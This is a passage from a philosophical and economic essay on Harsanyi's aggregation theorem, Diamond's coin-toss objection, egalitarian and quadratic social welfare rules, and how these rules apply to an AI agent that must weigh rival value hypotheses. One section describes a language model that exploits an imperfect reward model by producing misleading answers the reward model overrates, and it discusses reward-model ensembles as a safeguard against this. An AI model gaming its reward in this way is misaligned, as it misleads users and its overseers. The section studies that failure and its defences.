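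When outcomes are certain, all these rules respect unanimity, because raising some utilities and lowering none never makes an outcome worse. They can violate it when the choice involves lotteries. Suppose the agent with two linear hypotheses can divide its 100 units evenly, which wastes 20 of them and gives utilities of (0.4, 0.4). Or it can toss a fair coin and put all 100 units into the winning use, which gives (1, 0) or (0, 1).

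| Rule | Sure (0.4, 0.4) | Coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | Toss |
| Average of square roots | 0.63 | 0.5 | Sure outcome |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0 | Sure outcome |
| Product | 0.16 | 0 | Sure outcome |

The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 under each hypothesis, so it is better than the sure outcome under both, yet the last three rules rank the sure outcome higher. The square-root rule would do this even if the sure outcome were (0.26, 0.26), and the minimum and the product rank even a sure (0.01, 0.01) above the toss. Harsanyi's theorem implies that all three rules must violate a Pareto condition in some case, and in this one they violate even weak Pareto.

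### How things turn out

Defenders of such rules reply that unanimity about expectations is a poor guide when everyone can foresee that the result will be bad for someone. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, although more women die early without routine screening. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, use a simpler case to argue against treating expectations as decisive.

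Adam and Bill, both aged ten, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine leaves both with a considerable impairment, which has utility 0.8. The other gives one child perfect sight, with utility 1, and the other a severe impairment, with utility 0.65, with even chances for each child. The second medicine has a higher expected utility for each child, 0.825. But if Teresa were an egalitarian and knew that Adam would get perfect sight, she would choose the first medicine for Bill's sake. If she knew that Bill would, she would choose it for Adam's. Since she would choose the first medicine either way, she should choose it without knowing which child would get perfect sight. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call this the Principle of Full Information.

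Teresa could try to justify the gamble by pointing out that a guardian who cared only about Bill would have accepted it. They answer with a variation in which Teresa knows that the second medicine will cure Adam, while both guardians still think the odds are even. Bill's guardian favours the gamble, but nobody would think his mistake justifies the gamble to Bill. Teresa should care about the children's actual interests, and she knows that one of the guardians would object if fully informed.

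Marc Fleurbaey had already used the same principle, which economists call dominance, in a more general argument in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009). He imagines two possible courses of climate change. In one, the high latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. If the distribution of well-being ends up much worse in both, the change is certain to be harmful, even though nobody's expected utility is lower. He compares the decision-maker to someone with an omniscient adviser who shares their values. If the person can work out that the adviser would recommend the same option in every case, they can choose it without asking.

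The argument shows only that a person who prefers (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 0.65) when it is known who gets what should also prefer (0.8, 0.8) when this is not known. A utilitarian prefers (1, 0.65), since its total is higher, and so can accept the Principle of Full Information and still choose the gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa is right to be an egalitarian. They reject using Harsanyi's impartial observer to trade one person's loss against another's gain, because it neglects the separateness of persons.

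The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz gives a prioritarian version in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty* (2001). In one of his examples, two people can either have 10 units of well-being each for sure, or take a gamble in which one gets 16 and the other 5, with even chances of who gets which. The gamble is better for each of them, with an expectation of 10.5. But if the rule adds up the square roots of their well-being, the sure outcome scores 6.32 and the gamble scores 6.24 however it turns out. Rabinowicz proposes, here and in *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002), to keep the Pareto principle for outcomes and drop it for lotteries. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggested the opposite to him, keeping unanimity and giving up dominance, which Rabinowicz found too radical. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, writing with Chris Sanchirico, also ranks lotteries by the expected value of a function that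 penalizes inequality. According to Fleurbaey, the usual defence of such rules is that people's expected utilities don't reflect the inequalities a gamble may leave behind.

The argument does not apply to every risk. When Adam is the only patient, Teresa would want the gamble if she knew he would be lucky and the safe medicine if she knew he would not, so the Principle of Full Information does not settle the choice. The same holds if both children are certain to have the same luck. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that someone whom Adam and Bill had hired to promote their expected interests might have good reason to take the gamble for them, but they think a public body such as the Task Force has other duties as well.

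### Gambles that leave nobody behind

Suppose the coin toss leads to (1, 1) or (0, 0) instead. Each component still has an expected utility of 0.5, and the two always end up equal. The average of square roots is 0.5 for the toss and 0.63 for a sure (0.4, 0.4), so the rule still ranks the sure outcome higher. Fleurbaey considers this hard to justify, because concern about inequality cannot explain overruling everyone when there is no inequality. Rabinowicz accepts the consequence, arguing that what is morally better can differ from what is better for the person even when there is only one person.

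The product errs in the other direction. A sure (0.7, 0.7) has a product of 0.49, while a coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) has an expected product of 0.5. An agent that maximizes the expected product therefore chooses the toss, which lowers expected utility by 0.2 on both components.

Fleurbaey scores each outcome by its equally distributed equivalent, the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it. With square roots, this is the square of the average root, so the equivalent of (1, 0) is 0.25 and that of (1, 1) is 1. A toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) then scores 0.25, which is worse than a sure (0.4, 0.4), while a toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) scores 0.5, which is better. The minimum is already an equivalent of this kind, and so is the square root of the product. Fleurbaey proves that a continuous ranking must maximize the expected value of such an equivalent if it satisfies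 dominance and respects unanimity both when outcomes are certain and when everyone shares the same risk.

He also describes a version that takes more account of people's own expectations. It weights utilities by rank, such as two thirds for the lowest and one third for the highest. The toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) then scores one third, which is less than the 0.4 scored by (0.4, 0.4). If the same person stays ahead however the coin lands, the rule is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so it never goes against a unanimous preference between two gambles of that kind.

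All these solutions share a drawback. When a gamble affects only one component, the agent's choice can depend on the fixed value of the other. Suppose an agent that maximizes the expected minimum can no longer influence the wild places, so utility under hypothesis 2 is fixed. It must choose between a sure 0.4 under hypothesis 1 and an even chance of 1 or 0. If the fixed utility is 1, it takes the gamble, which has an expected minimum of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the sure option. If the fixed utility is 0.3, it refuses, because the gamble's expected minimum is 0.15 and the sure option's is 0.3. If the fixed utility is 0, it is indifferent between the two options and would not mind wasting the money. Fleurbaey gives the example of the dead, whose well-being nobody can change. Under his rules, the risks that present and future generations should take may depend on how well people lived in the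 distant past. Leaving the dead out would make the ranking depend on the date of the evaluation, which he considers a deep failure of rationality.

The difficulty leads back to Harsanyi's weighted sum. Suppose we accept unanimity only when everyone who faces a risk faces the same one. We can then compare three prospects for Ann and Bob that depend on a fair coin.

| Prospect | Ann, heads | Bob, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, tails |
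|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| V′ | 4.01 | 2 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Z | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

V′ is better than V, because Ann expects 2.01 instead of 2 and Bob is unaffected. V is better than Z, because both expect 2 instead of 1.99. So V′ is better than Z. But someone with even a moderate preference for equality ranks Z's outcome above V′'s whichever way the coin lands, preferring (2.99, 2.99) to (4.01, 2) after heads and (0.99, 0.99) to (0.01, 2) after tails. By dominance, Z is then at least as good as V′, which contradicts the first ranking. Fleurbaey shows that dominance and this narrow kind of unanimity lead to a weighted sum of expected utilities. He regards the result as much stronger than Harsanyi's theorem, since it does not assume the expected-utility axioms for the overall ranking. It is also harder to dismiss, because when Ann takes a risk alone, nobody can say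 in advance that the result will certainly be bad for someone.

### Schwarz's criticism and Broome's defence

*Harsanyi's trick*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, objects to the theorem on more general grounds. Suppose a holiday's value is some function of only its distance and duration, each on a scale from 0 to 1. We extend that function to lotteries over holidays by taking expected values, and we define a lottery's distance and duration as the averages over its possible holidays. If the longest trip with no stay and the longest stay at home are equally good, and both are better than no holiday, then the value of every holiday is its distance plus its duration.

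Schwarz argues that this result can't be right, because nobody said whether to measure distance in kilometres or by the logarithm of kilometres, and value cannot be linear in both. He traces the result to an assumption that no single premise states. If value depends only on distance and duration, and a lottery's distance and duration are the averages over its outcomes, then the lottery must be exactly as good as a sure holiday with those averages. For the agent's coin toss, this means that a toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is exactly as good as a sure (0.5, 0.5), which anyone who cares about balance denies. In Schwarz's view, each premise looks harmless alone, but together they exclude diminishing returns and interactions between the components.

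The analogy with distance partly fails, because Harsanyi's components rank lotteries, and those rankings fix each utility scale except for its zero and unit. Kilometres and their logarithms are both acceptable measures of distance because neither has to represent preferences. Replacing someone's utility by its logarithm would misrepresent which gambles they prefer, so the theorem's conclusion does not depend on an arbitrary choice of that kind. The remaining criticism is that Pareto indifference is far more demanding for lotteries than for sure outcomes. A reader replied to Schwarz that any proof could be called a trick on these grounds.

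John Broome, a leading defender of the theorem in ethics, asks his opponents which premise they reject. In his version, the components represent what is good for each person rather than what each person prefers, so the Pareto condition expresses the idea that overall good depends only on the good of individuals. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this ethical individualism and quote Harsanyi's remark that it leaves no place for "the separate interests of a superindividual state". An ex post egalitarian must hold that one lottery can be worse than another even though it is better for every person, and Broome can fairly ask for whose sake it is worse.

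He can also accommodate fairness, because a person's good may include more than health or money. If it is bad for someone to end up with nothing while another gets everything, their utility should reflect that. Suppose the loser's utility is then −0.3 instead of 0. Each person's expected utility from the toss falls to 0.35, so both now prefer a sure 0.4, which also gives the higher plain sum. Fleurbaey finds this approach attractive but unfinished. Somebody still has to decide how much to subtract, and some simple ways of doing so turn the approach back into ex post egalitarianism.

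Broome similarly interpreted prioritarianism by putting the concave function inside each person's utility. With square roots, an even chance of 16 or 5 units of well-being is only as good for someone as a sure 9.7, so in Rabinowicz's example both people prefer the sure 10 and nobody overrules them. Adler and Holtug (2025), in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, confirm that the other premises then lead to a prioritarian ranking with the same concave function. Rabinowicz objects that the extra weight for the worse off is a moral weight, which answers John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism treats many people as if they were one. It therefore should not affect how one person's possible gains are weighed against the same person's possible losses. Parfit told Rabinowicz that he understood the view this way too.

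Rabinowicz, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can therefore answer Broome's question directly. They reject the Pareto condition for lotteries and keep it for sure outcomes. This position is coherent, but it requires them to call some options worse even though they are better for everyone in expectation.

### From persons to value hypotheses

Teresa's argument depends on there being two children, one of whom will have to live with the worse result. The agent's two value hypotheses are different, because at most one of them is right and a hypothesis does not suffer if the agent neglects it. Rabinowicz's reason for the weights also seems not to apply, since the agent is weighing ways its own action might turn out, which is more like one person's choice under risk than a conflict between people.

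The Principle of Full Information shows the difference. The agent doesn't know how the coin will land or which hypothesis is right. If it knew both, it would prefer the toss if the coin lands heads and hypothesis 1 is right, but the sure 0.4 if the coin lands heads and hypothesis 2 is right. So the principle doesn't settle which option to choose, just as it doesn't when Adam is the only patient.

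Suppose the agent can learn either how the coin lands or which hypothesis is right, but not both. If it learns how the coin lands, it must choose between (0.4, 0.4) and, say, (1, 0), and an agent that favours balance chooses (0.4, 0.4) however the coin lands. If it learns which hypothesis is right, it must choose between a sure 0.4 and an even chance of 1 or 0 on the only scale that now matters, and the gamble is better by 0.5 to 0.4 whichever hypothesis is right. The first line of reasoning implies that the agent should take the sure outcome, while the second implies that it should toss the coin. The second argument doesn't apply to Teresa, because there is no fact for her to discover about which child counts. An agent that maximizes the average, with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, chooses the toss in both cases.

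This is a serious objection to using an ex post rule for value hypotheses. If one of the hypotheses is right, the agent knows that the toss has the higher expected value by the true standard but refuses it.

There are still reasons to answer the other way. The hypotheses may stand for the convictions of actual people, for example when a fund spends money that two groups of donors have pooled. Both groups will see how their money was spent, and if the coin gives everything to one group's purpose, the other group may have the same complaint that Bill would have. That complaint is about how the fund treated them, so it would be just as valid if their conviction were false.

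One could also hold that an agent should be cautious about value itself, because ending up with nothing of what really matters is worse than an average implies. A simple way to do this is to maximize p₁√u₁ + p₂√u₂. But like an agent with concave hypotheses, this one would refuse good gambles even if it were certain of hypothesis 1. Fleurbaey avoids this problem by squaring the sum for each outcome, so that the score is just u₁ when the agent has credence 1 in hypothesis 1. The agent is then averse only to imbalance between its hypotheses. It would still turn down the toss, and so choose against every view it takes seriously.

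If balance itself is valuable, an agent can include the claim that it is as one more hypothesis with its own credence, as in the earlier example that ended in an even split. This applies Broome's strategy to hypotheses and keeps all of Harsanyi's premises.

### Averages and minimums of learned reward models

A separate reason for caution is that the utility numbers themselves may be wrong. Developers fit a reward function, also called a reward model, to people's comparisons of answers, and a language model trained heavily to maximize its score finds answers that the reward model overrates. A common precaution is to fit several reward models to the same task and use the average or the lowest of their scores.

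Suppose five reward models all score an ordinary answer at 0.6. Four of them score a misleading answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at 0.1. The misleading answer's average is 0.82 and its minimum is 0.1, so only the minimum rule prefers the ordinary answer. But suppose four models score an excellent answer at 0.9 and the fifth, which has learned something wrong, scores it at 0.5. The average is again 0.82, but the minimum is 0.5, so the minimum rule picks the ordinary answer over the better one.

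Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested such rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, which gave them a known standard to check results against, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. Taking the lowest of the smaller models' scores, or subtracting a penalty where they disagreed, reduced the damage from training too hard against any single one of them.

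An experiment of this kind has little bearing on whether a combining rule should favour balance between rival values, because the reward models are rough estimates of one standard and the researchers judge success by that standard alone. A low score from one model is evidence that the others may be wrong, and an agent that maximized expected utility with accurate credences would also lower its estimate. The raw average does not adjust for that evidence, so a rule that outperforms it has not necessarily outperformed Harsanyi's sum. Taking the minimum also does not help when all the reward models make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same comparisons.

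The dispute would matter in practice if the scores represented two groups of users who want different things. Suppose one style of answer scores (1, 0), another (0, 1) and a bland one (0.4, 0.4). A system that maximizes the expected minimum always gives the bland answer. A system that chose between the first two styles at random would average 0.5 with each group, but half of the answers each group received would be useless to it.

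## Diamond's objection and the rules that give up independence

Ex post egalitarians keep the expected-utility axioms for the agent's own ranking and drop the Pareto principle for lotteries. Other critics of Harsanyi keep the Pareto principle for lotteries but have to give up independence, because they calculate each component's expected utility first and then combine those expectations with a formula that favours balance. Fleurbaey calls this ex ante egalitarianism and counts the economist Peter Diamond among its advocates. Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a two-page comment on Harsanyi's paper, gave the example that the others start from.

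A government has one indivisible good, say a kidney, and two people, Ann and Bob, have equal claims to it. It can give the kidney to Ann, or it can toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Because the claims are equal, the government is indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Bob. Diamond thinks the toss is better than either, because it gives Bob a chance that he wouldn't have if the kidney simply went to Ann.

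This breaks independence. The government is indifferent between "Ann" and "Bob", so independence requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with "Bob". Mixing "Ann" with "Bob" gives the toss, in which Ann gets the kidney on heads and Bob gets it on tails. Mixing "Bob" with "Bob" just gives Bob the kidney. So the toss can be no better than giving the kidney to Bob outright. The same follows from expected values. If W is 1 whoever gets the kidney, the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. No utility function can rank a lottery above all its possible outcomes, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it.

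The Pareto conditions don't rank the toss against the gift, since Bob prefers the toss and Ann prefers the gift. Diamond can therefore accept all of them. He was also willing to accept independence for a person choosing for themselves, but he thought a society should care about how it makes a choice as well as the outcome.

The usual defence of independence is that heads and tails exclude each other, so what would have happened on tails cannot affect how good it is for Ann to have the kidney on heads. Many people feel that it can in this case. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal 1992) quotes a judge who shared this view. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots. The judge said that lots put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guard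 against "partiality and oppression".

### Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule

Epstein and Segal turn Diamond's intuition into a theorem. They keep Harsanyi's assumption that each person obeys the expected-utility axioms, as well as strong Pareto and continuity for society. They replace independence with two axioms that together are much weaker.

Randomization preference says that if society is indifferent between two lotteries, and at least one person strictly prefers the first while another strictly prefers the second, society prefers a fair coin toss between the lotteries to either one. This generalizes Diamond's judgement. Mixture symmetry requires that if society is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between mixing them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 and mixing them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and likewise for any other pair of probabilities. For example, if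 Ann's and Bob's claims balance, favouring Ann in the draw is exactly as bad as favouring Bob by the same amount.

A ranking satisfies all these axioms exactly when it can be represented by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, meaning a sum of multiples of the utilities, their squares and the products of pairs. The function must rise when anyone's expected utility rises, and it must score the midpoint between two equally good points higher than the points themselves. The easy half of the proof shows that quadratic functions satisfy mixture symmetry. If we shift the odds steadily from one lottery to another, each person's expected utility changes at a constant rate, so the quadratic function traces a parabola. When the two lotteries are equally good, the parabola has the same height at both ends and is therefore symmetrical about the middle, as mixture symmetry requires.

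For two people whom the rule treats alike, the function can be

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities and λ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If λ were 1, W would be the square of u₁ + u₂, which ranks everything as the plain sum does. Lower values of λ mean a stronger dislike of unequal expectations, and at 0 only the product counts. With λ = ½, giving Ann the kidney scores 0.5 and tossing the coin, which gives each person an expected utility of ½, scores 0.75.

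Epstein and Segal wrote about people, but we can apply their function to the agent dividing 100 units between A and B. The agent's hypotheses are linear, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, so the weighted average gives everything to A. Suppose the agent first multiplies each expected utility by its credence and then uses the function above. It gives A about 73 units and B about 27 when λ = ½, but it gives everything to A once λ reaches ⅔. A mild preference for balance therefore need not produce any compromise.

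The rule also makes the agent give up some benefit in order to toss a coin. Suppose that tossing the coin delays the operation, so that the kidney does the winner only nine tenths as much good. With λ = ½, the toss scores 0.61, which still beats giving Ann a fresh kidney at 0.5. Yet whichever way the coin lands, one person gets a delayed kidney and the other gets nothing, which scores 0.41. Someone who shares Diamond's intuition may think the fairer process is worth the lost tenth, but an agent that does not care about the process gains nothing in return.

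### Minimums, products and parliaments

Several other rules also combine expected utilities nonlinearly. The simplest ranks options by their lowest expected utility under any hypothesis. In the 100-unit example, it gives each use 50 units whatever the credences. Multiplying each utility by its credence before taking the minimum is worse, because equalizing 0.6x and 0.4(100 − x) gives A, the likelier hypothesis, only 40 units. Dividing by the credences instead gives a 60/40 split. Ranking by the minimum also violates strong Pareto, because it ignores gains under any hypothesis except the one with the lowest expected utility.

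In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed another rule, under which two bargainers should agree on the option that maximizes the product of their gains. Each party's gain is its expected utility minus what it would have if the talks failed. If failure wastes the whole resource, giving one party x of the 100 units makes the product x(100 − x), which is largest at 50.

Nash's product gives the bargainers equal weight. In a 2022 series of posts on what he calls geometric rationality, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, uses credences as exponents. Applied to the agent's hypotheses, his rule maximizes the weighted geometric mean u₁^0.6 × u₂^0.4, which gives a 60/40 division. Garrabrant acknowledges that agents who follow such rules will sometimes want to randomize and so cannot satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

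Taking the logarithm of this product gives 0.6 log u₁ + 0.4 log u₂, which looks like the logarithmic utility that produced a 60/40 division earlier, but here the logarithm applies to the expectation. An agent certain of hypothesis 1 would maximize expected u₁, and so would take a coin flip between 100 units and nothing over 30 sure units. The rule doesn't depend on the unit used for each hypothesis's utility, because multiplying u₂ by ten multiplies every option's score by the same number. It does depend on where the zero is, so adding 20 to every value of u₂ raises A's share from 60 to 72. If the agent gives any weight to a hypothesis on which every available option is worth zero, all the scores are zero and the rule gives no guidance.

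In a parliament of moral theories with seats in proportion to credence, a plain majority vote on the 100 units would give everything to A, since hypothesis 1 has 60 per cent of the seats. To prevent this, Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that the delegates should believe that each motion's chance of passing equals its share of the votes, even though the motion with the most votes always wins. They would then regard deadlock as a 60 per cent chance of everything going to A and a 40 per cent chance of everything going to B. That is worth 60 under hypothesis 1 and 40 under hypothesis 2. If the hypotheses are linear, no division is better than deadlock for both sides, so the natural agreement is 60/40.

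| Rule | Best division, A to B | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Credence-weighted average | 100 to 0 | Nothing |
| Quadratic rule, λ = ½ | 73 to 27 | Independence |
| Lowest expected utility | 50 to 50 | Independence, strong Pareto |
| Nash product | 50 to 50 | Independence |
| Geometric rule | 60 to 40 | Independence |
| Parliament | 60 to 40 | Independence, and usually any fixed ranking |

All the rules in the table that use a formula obey Pareto indifference. If utility is linear in the units under both hypotheses, then under each one a sure 60/40 division has the same expected utility as a lottery that gives all 100 units to A with probability 0.6 and to B otherwise. The geometric rule therefore ranks the two equally. A designer who adopts this rule to prevent an AI from staking everything on one hypothesis may get an AI that is indifferent between dividing the units and staking them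 all on one hypothesis chosen by lottery.

An agent using these rules also has to apply them to all its decisions at once. Suppose it has 100 units this year and another 100 next year. This year a unit produces three times as much in A as in B, and next year the reverse is true. If the agent applies the geometric rule separately each year, it divides the units 60/40 both times, for a total of 240 under hypothesis 1 and 160 under hypothesis 2. If it gives everything to A this year and everything to B next year, the total is 300 under each. An agent using the geometric rule would choose that plan if it ranked two-year plans. With the weighted average, it can choose the same plan by treating each year on its own, since 0.6 × 3 is more than 0.4 × 1 this year and 0.4 × 3 is more than 0.6 × 1 next year. Independence allows an agent to break its choices into parts. The philosophers Hilary Greaves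 and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a bargaining approach to moral uncertainty. They found it less easily dominated by improbable theories with enormous stakes than the weighted average, but tentatively concluded that the weighted average was the better method overall.

### Several objectives and one reward function

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often want one reward function that balances several rewards, such as speed and safety. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem that limits how designers can do this. A reward function is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. In the paper, an objective is a rule that ranks all policies using the expected total each policy earns under each reward. If a single Markovian reward function yields the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the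 original rewards does too.

Skalse and Abate's theorem does not follow directly from Harsanyi's. Harsanyi assumes finitely many outcomes and applies Pareto indifference to every possible lottery over them. In reinforcement learning, an outcome is an endless sequence of states and actions, there may be infinitely many sequences, and the only lotteries available are those that some policy produces in the given environment. They point out that Harsanyi's result can fail under such restrictions, so they needed a new proof.

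It follows that the minimum of several expected rewards cannot be expressed as one reward function, unless the same reward is lowest for every policy. A lexicographic objective, which ranks policies by the first reward and uses the next only to break ties, cannot be expressed this way either if at least two of the rewards each vary across policies and rank them neither identically nor in exactly opposite orders. The same holds, apart from trivial cases, for maximizing one reward while keeping another above a threshold, and for counting how many rewards reach their thresholds.

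Skalse and Abate use memory to explain why a Markovian reward can't always express the goal of maximizing the minimum of several rewards. Which reward the agent should pursue next may depend on how much of each it has already collected, but a Markovian reward always has an optimal policy without memory. Diamond's coin gives a simpler reason. The robot earns 1 under the first reward for opening the red door and 1 under the second for opening the blue one. Its minimum expected reward is 0 if it always opens the same door and ½ if it chooses at random. But any single reward function gives the random policy the average of the two doors' scores, so it can't rank that policy above both. A reward function with memory would have the same limitation, because the expected reward would still be an average.

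The limitation applies to ranking all the policies. If the designers only need one policy to come out best, and it requires neither memory nor chance, they can always write a reward function that ranks it first. Skalse and Abate reply that training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They suggest specialized algorithms for objectives that no single reward captures. An AI trained this way would have the kind of preferences Diamond defended, so the arguments about coins apply to it.

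### Tossing the coin again

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in a 1975 paper subtitled "Do Welfare Economists Have a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality?" He saw no reason why independence should bind individuals but not societies. He added that anyone who finds the weighted sum insufficiently egalitarian should instead reject the Pareto condition and admit to sometimes putting equality ahead of people's welfare. Segal's *Randomization and fairness* lists two of Harsanyi's more specific points. He argued that a lottery does not produce an equal allocation, because one person ends up with the good and the other with nothing. He also argued that it does not relieve the decision-maker of responsibility, since nobody has to follow the result of a coin toss.

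The last point leads to a well-known difficulty. Suppose the government tosses the coin and Ann wins. It now faces the same choice between giving Ann the kidney and tossing a coin, and if the toss was better before, it should be better now. So the government keeps tossing and never treats anyone. The same happens to an agent that maximizes the product of expected utilities and can fund only one of its two programmes. Funding either one outright scores 0 and a toss scores ¼, so it tosses. If the coin selects pain relief, funding it still scores 0 and another toss still scores ¼, so it tosses again. If each toss costs money, the agent can spend everything on tosses.

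Mark Machina gave the standard answer in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). In his example, a mother has one ticket to Disney World and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She tosses a coin in front of them and Abigail wins. Benjamin might say that his mother is back where she started and ought to toss again, but she can reply that he has already had his chance. The argument for tossing again assumes consequentialism, in the special sense that the agent must ignore whatever might have happened but didn't. Machina rejects that assumption for agents whose preferences violate independence, since a risk that someone has already run may still matter.

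Epstein and Segal show how to do this with numbers. Ann and Bob both need a treatment that only one of them can get, and it is worth 10 to whoever gets it. There are also two units of money to share. A person's first unit is worth 2 and their second is worth 1. Society maximizes the product of expected utilities, so its best plan is to toss a coin for the treatment and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects 7, and the product is 49. Now suppose Ann wins the toss. If society starts afresh, it finds that sticking to the plan yields utilities of 12 and 2, a product of 24, while giving Bob both units of money yields 10 and 3, a product of 30. It therefore abandons the plan.

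The remedy is to keep counting the outcome that the coin toss ruled out. Had Bob won, Ann would have had 2 and Bob 12. Averaged with those numbers, the original plan gives 7 and 7, for a product of 49, while giving Bob all the money gives 6 and 7.5, for a product of 45, so society keeps to the plan. Epstein and Segal prove that a quadratic rule adjusted in this way is still quadratic, with new weights that favour whoever would have done worse if the coin had landed the other way. For the agent with two programmes, funding pain relief after the toss scores ¼, and tossing again scores only ¼ × ¾ = 3/16, because two tosses would make the odds three to one for the wild places.

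This answers the objection that Diamond's followers must keep tossing a coin forever, and it fits how people usually think about a fair draw. The drawback is that what an agent should do now depends on past chances, so an agent that has lost its records can't tell what to do. That may be acceptable for a government, but an AI that restarts without its memory, or passes a task to a copy of itself, would also need to pass on a history of its tosses.

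### The great lottery of nature

Keeping such a history raises the question of where it starts. Harsanyi also argued that even if chance makes an allocation fairer, we don't need to toss a coin, because accidents of birth and life history have already supplied the chance. He asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If everyone had an equal chance of being born with good genes, Diamond's reasoning seems to require either nothing more of us or a second lottery for genes.

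Epstein and Segal accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. Once nature has tossed the coin, people no longer have equal claims, so a second toss makes things worse. In their example, surgeons can transplant organs without risk or cost. Someone's kidneys fail, and society can either do nothing or choose a person at random to exchange kidneys with the patient. A utilitarian who adds up utilities must be indifferent, because one person has the bad kidneys either way. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, society should not make the exchange. Nearly everyone would agree, although a utilitarian could fairly reply that a policy of random exchanges would cause fear.

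Epstein and Segal's answer works less well when the question is whether to hold a lottery at all. Suppose one of two people has to go to war, and they differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. Drafting whoever has green eyes looks outrageous. But if society had fixed that rule before they were born, the chance that determined their eye color would have served as the lottery, and on Epstein and Segal's account holding another would be wrong. Whether a lottery is called for depends on whether society is still indifferent between the two people. Epstein and Segal say their theory does not settle this, because it does not specify when the history starts or what weights people have at that point. So the theory is compatible with almost any verdict about a particular lottery. Harsanyi has shown that Diamond's intuition needs an account of which chances count, which the formal theories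 don't provide, but he has not shown that chance has no moral value.

### Fairness as part of the outcome

John Broome's strategy of counting unfairness as part of a person's good also offers a reply to Diamond, which accepts his judgement about the kidney but denies that it violates independence. If Bob has a grievance when the government passes him over, then "Ann gets the kidney and Bob never had a chance" differs from "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss". Suppose that getting the kidney is worth 1 to either person, losing a fair toss is worth 0.2, and never having a chance is worth 0. The outright gift then has a total utility of 1 and the toss 1.2, so a plain sum ranks the toss higher. Because no outcome of the toss is now the same as the outright gift, independence no longer applies as it did before.

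People could escape any axiom by describing outcomes finely enough, so Broome allows only distinctions that it is rational to care about, which he thinks include distinctions of fairness. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, reports a problem that Broome himself raised. The unfairness of Ann's having the kidney is not really a feature of that outcome, because it depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed differently. The expected-utility axioms require lotteries that combine outcomes freely, including one in which "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is certain, which is contradictory because a fair toss could have gone the other way.

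Karni avoids the problem by treating whole procedures as outcomes. "Toss a fair coin for the kidney" is one outcome and "give it to Ann" is another, and a lottery in Harsanyi's sense picks a procedure by chance. Each person's utility can depend in any way on the odds within a procedure. For instance, if Ann and Bob each value a procedure at the square root of their own chance of getting the kidney, their utilities add up to 1 for an outright gift to either and about 1.41 for a fair toss. Harsanyi's axioms apply only to lotteries over procedures, so the combined utility is still a weighted sum, and in this example it is higher for the toss.

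So tossing a coin to decide who gets the kidney outright differs from adopting a procedure in which a coin decides, even though Ann's chances are the same. Karni returns to the mother with the ticket, who could toss the coin in another room and announce only the result, or toss it in front of the children. If they don't know about the toss, the ticket looks to them like a gift to a favourite. Karni asks us to imagine people choosing among lotteries behind a "veil of amnesia", knowing that they will remember the procedure and forget how they came by it.

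Karni also treats fairness as part of people's own preferences, unlike Epstein and Segal. Suppose three people need a kidney, and one of them, A, can choose between giving them chances of 40, 60 and 0 per cent and giving them 40, 30 and 30 per cent. A's own chance is the same either way. If people care only about themselves, as Epstein and Segal's approach suggests, A should be indifferent, but Karni expects that A may prefer the more even odds, and notes that this could be tested. Once the procedures already include whatever fairness people care about, a further preference for tossing a coin between them serves no purpose. He shows that a quadratic rule would then violate the basic requirement that a lottery between a better option and a worse one should rank between them.

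Karni's construction is consistent, and for people it seems the most natural way to keep both Diamond's verdict and Harsanyi's theorem. But it weakens the theorem, which no longer settles the cases people disagree about. The theorem takes as given how much Ann and Bob value a fair procedure, and depending on that, the weighted sum can match Diamond's verdict, Harsanyi's or anything in between.

### What survives without the expected-utility axioms

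If independence is doubtful, we can ask how much of Harsanyi's conclusion needs it. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) prove a version of the theorem without assuming completeness, continuity or independence for individuals or society. They start with a single ranking of prospects. A prospect lists the ways one person's life might go, with a probability for each. Everybody shares this ranking, so it also allows comparisons between people. Three axioms connect it with the ranking of lotteries for the whole society.

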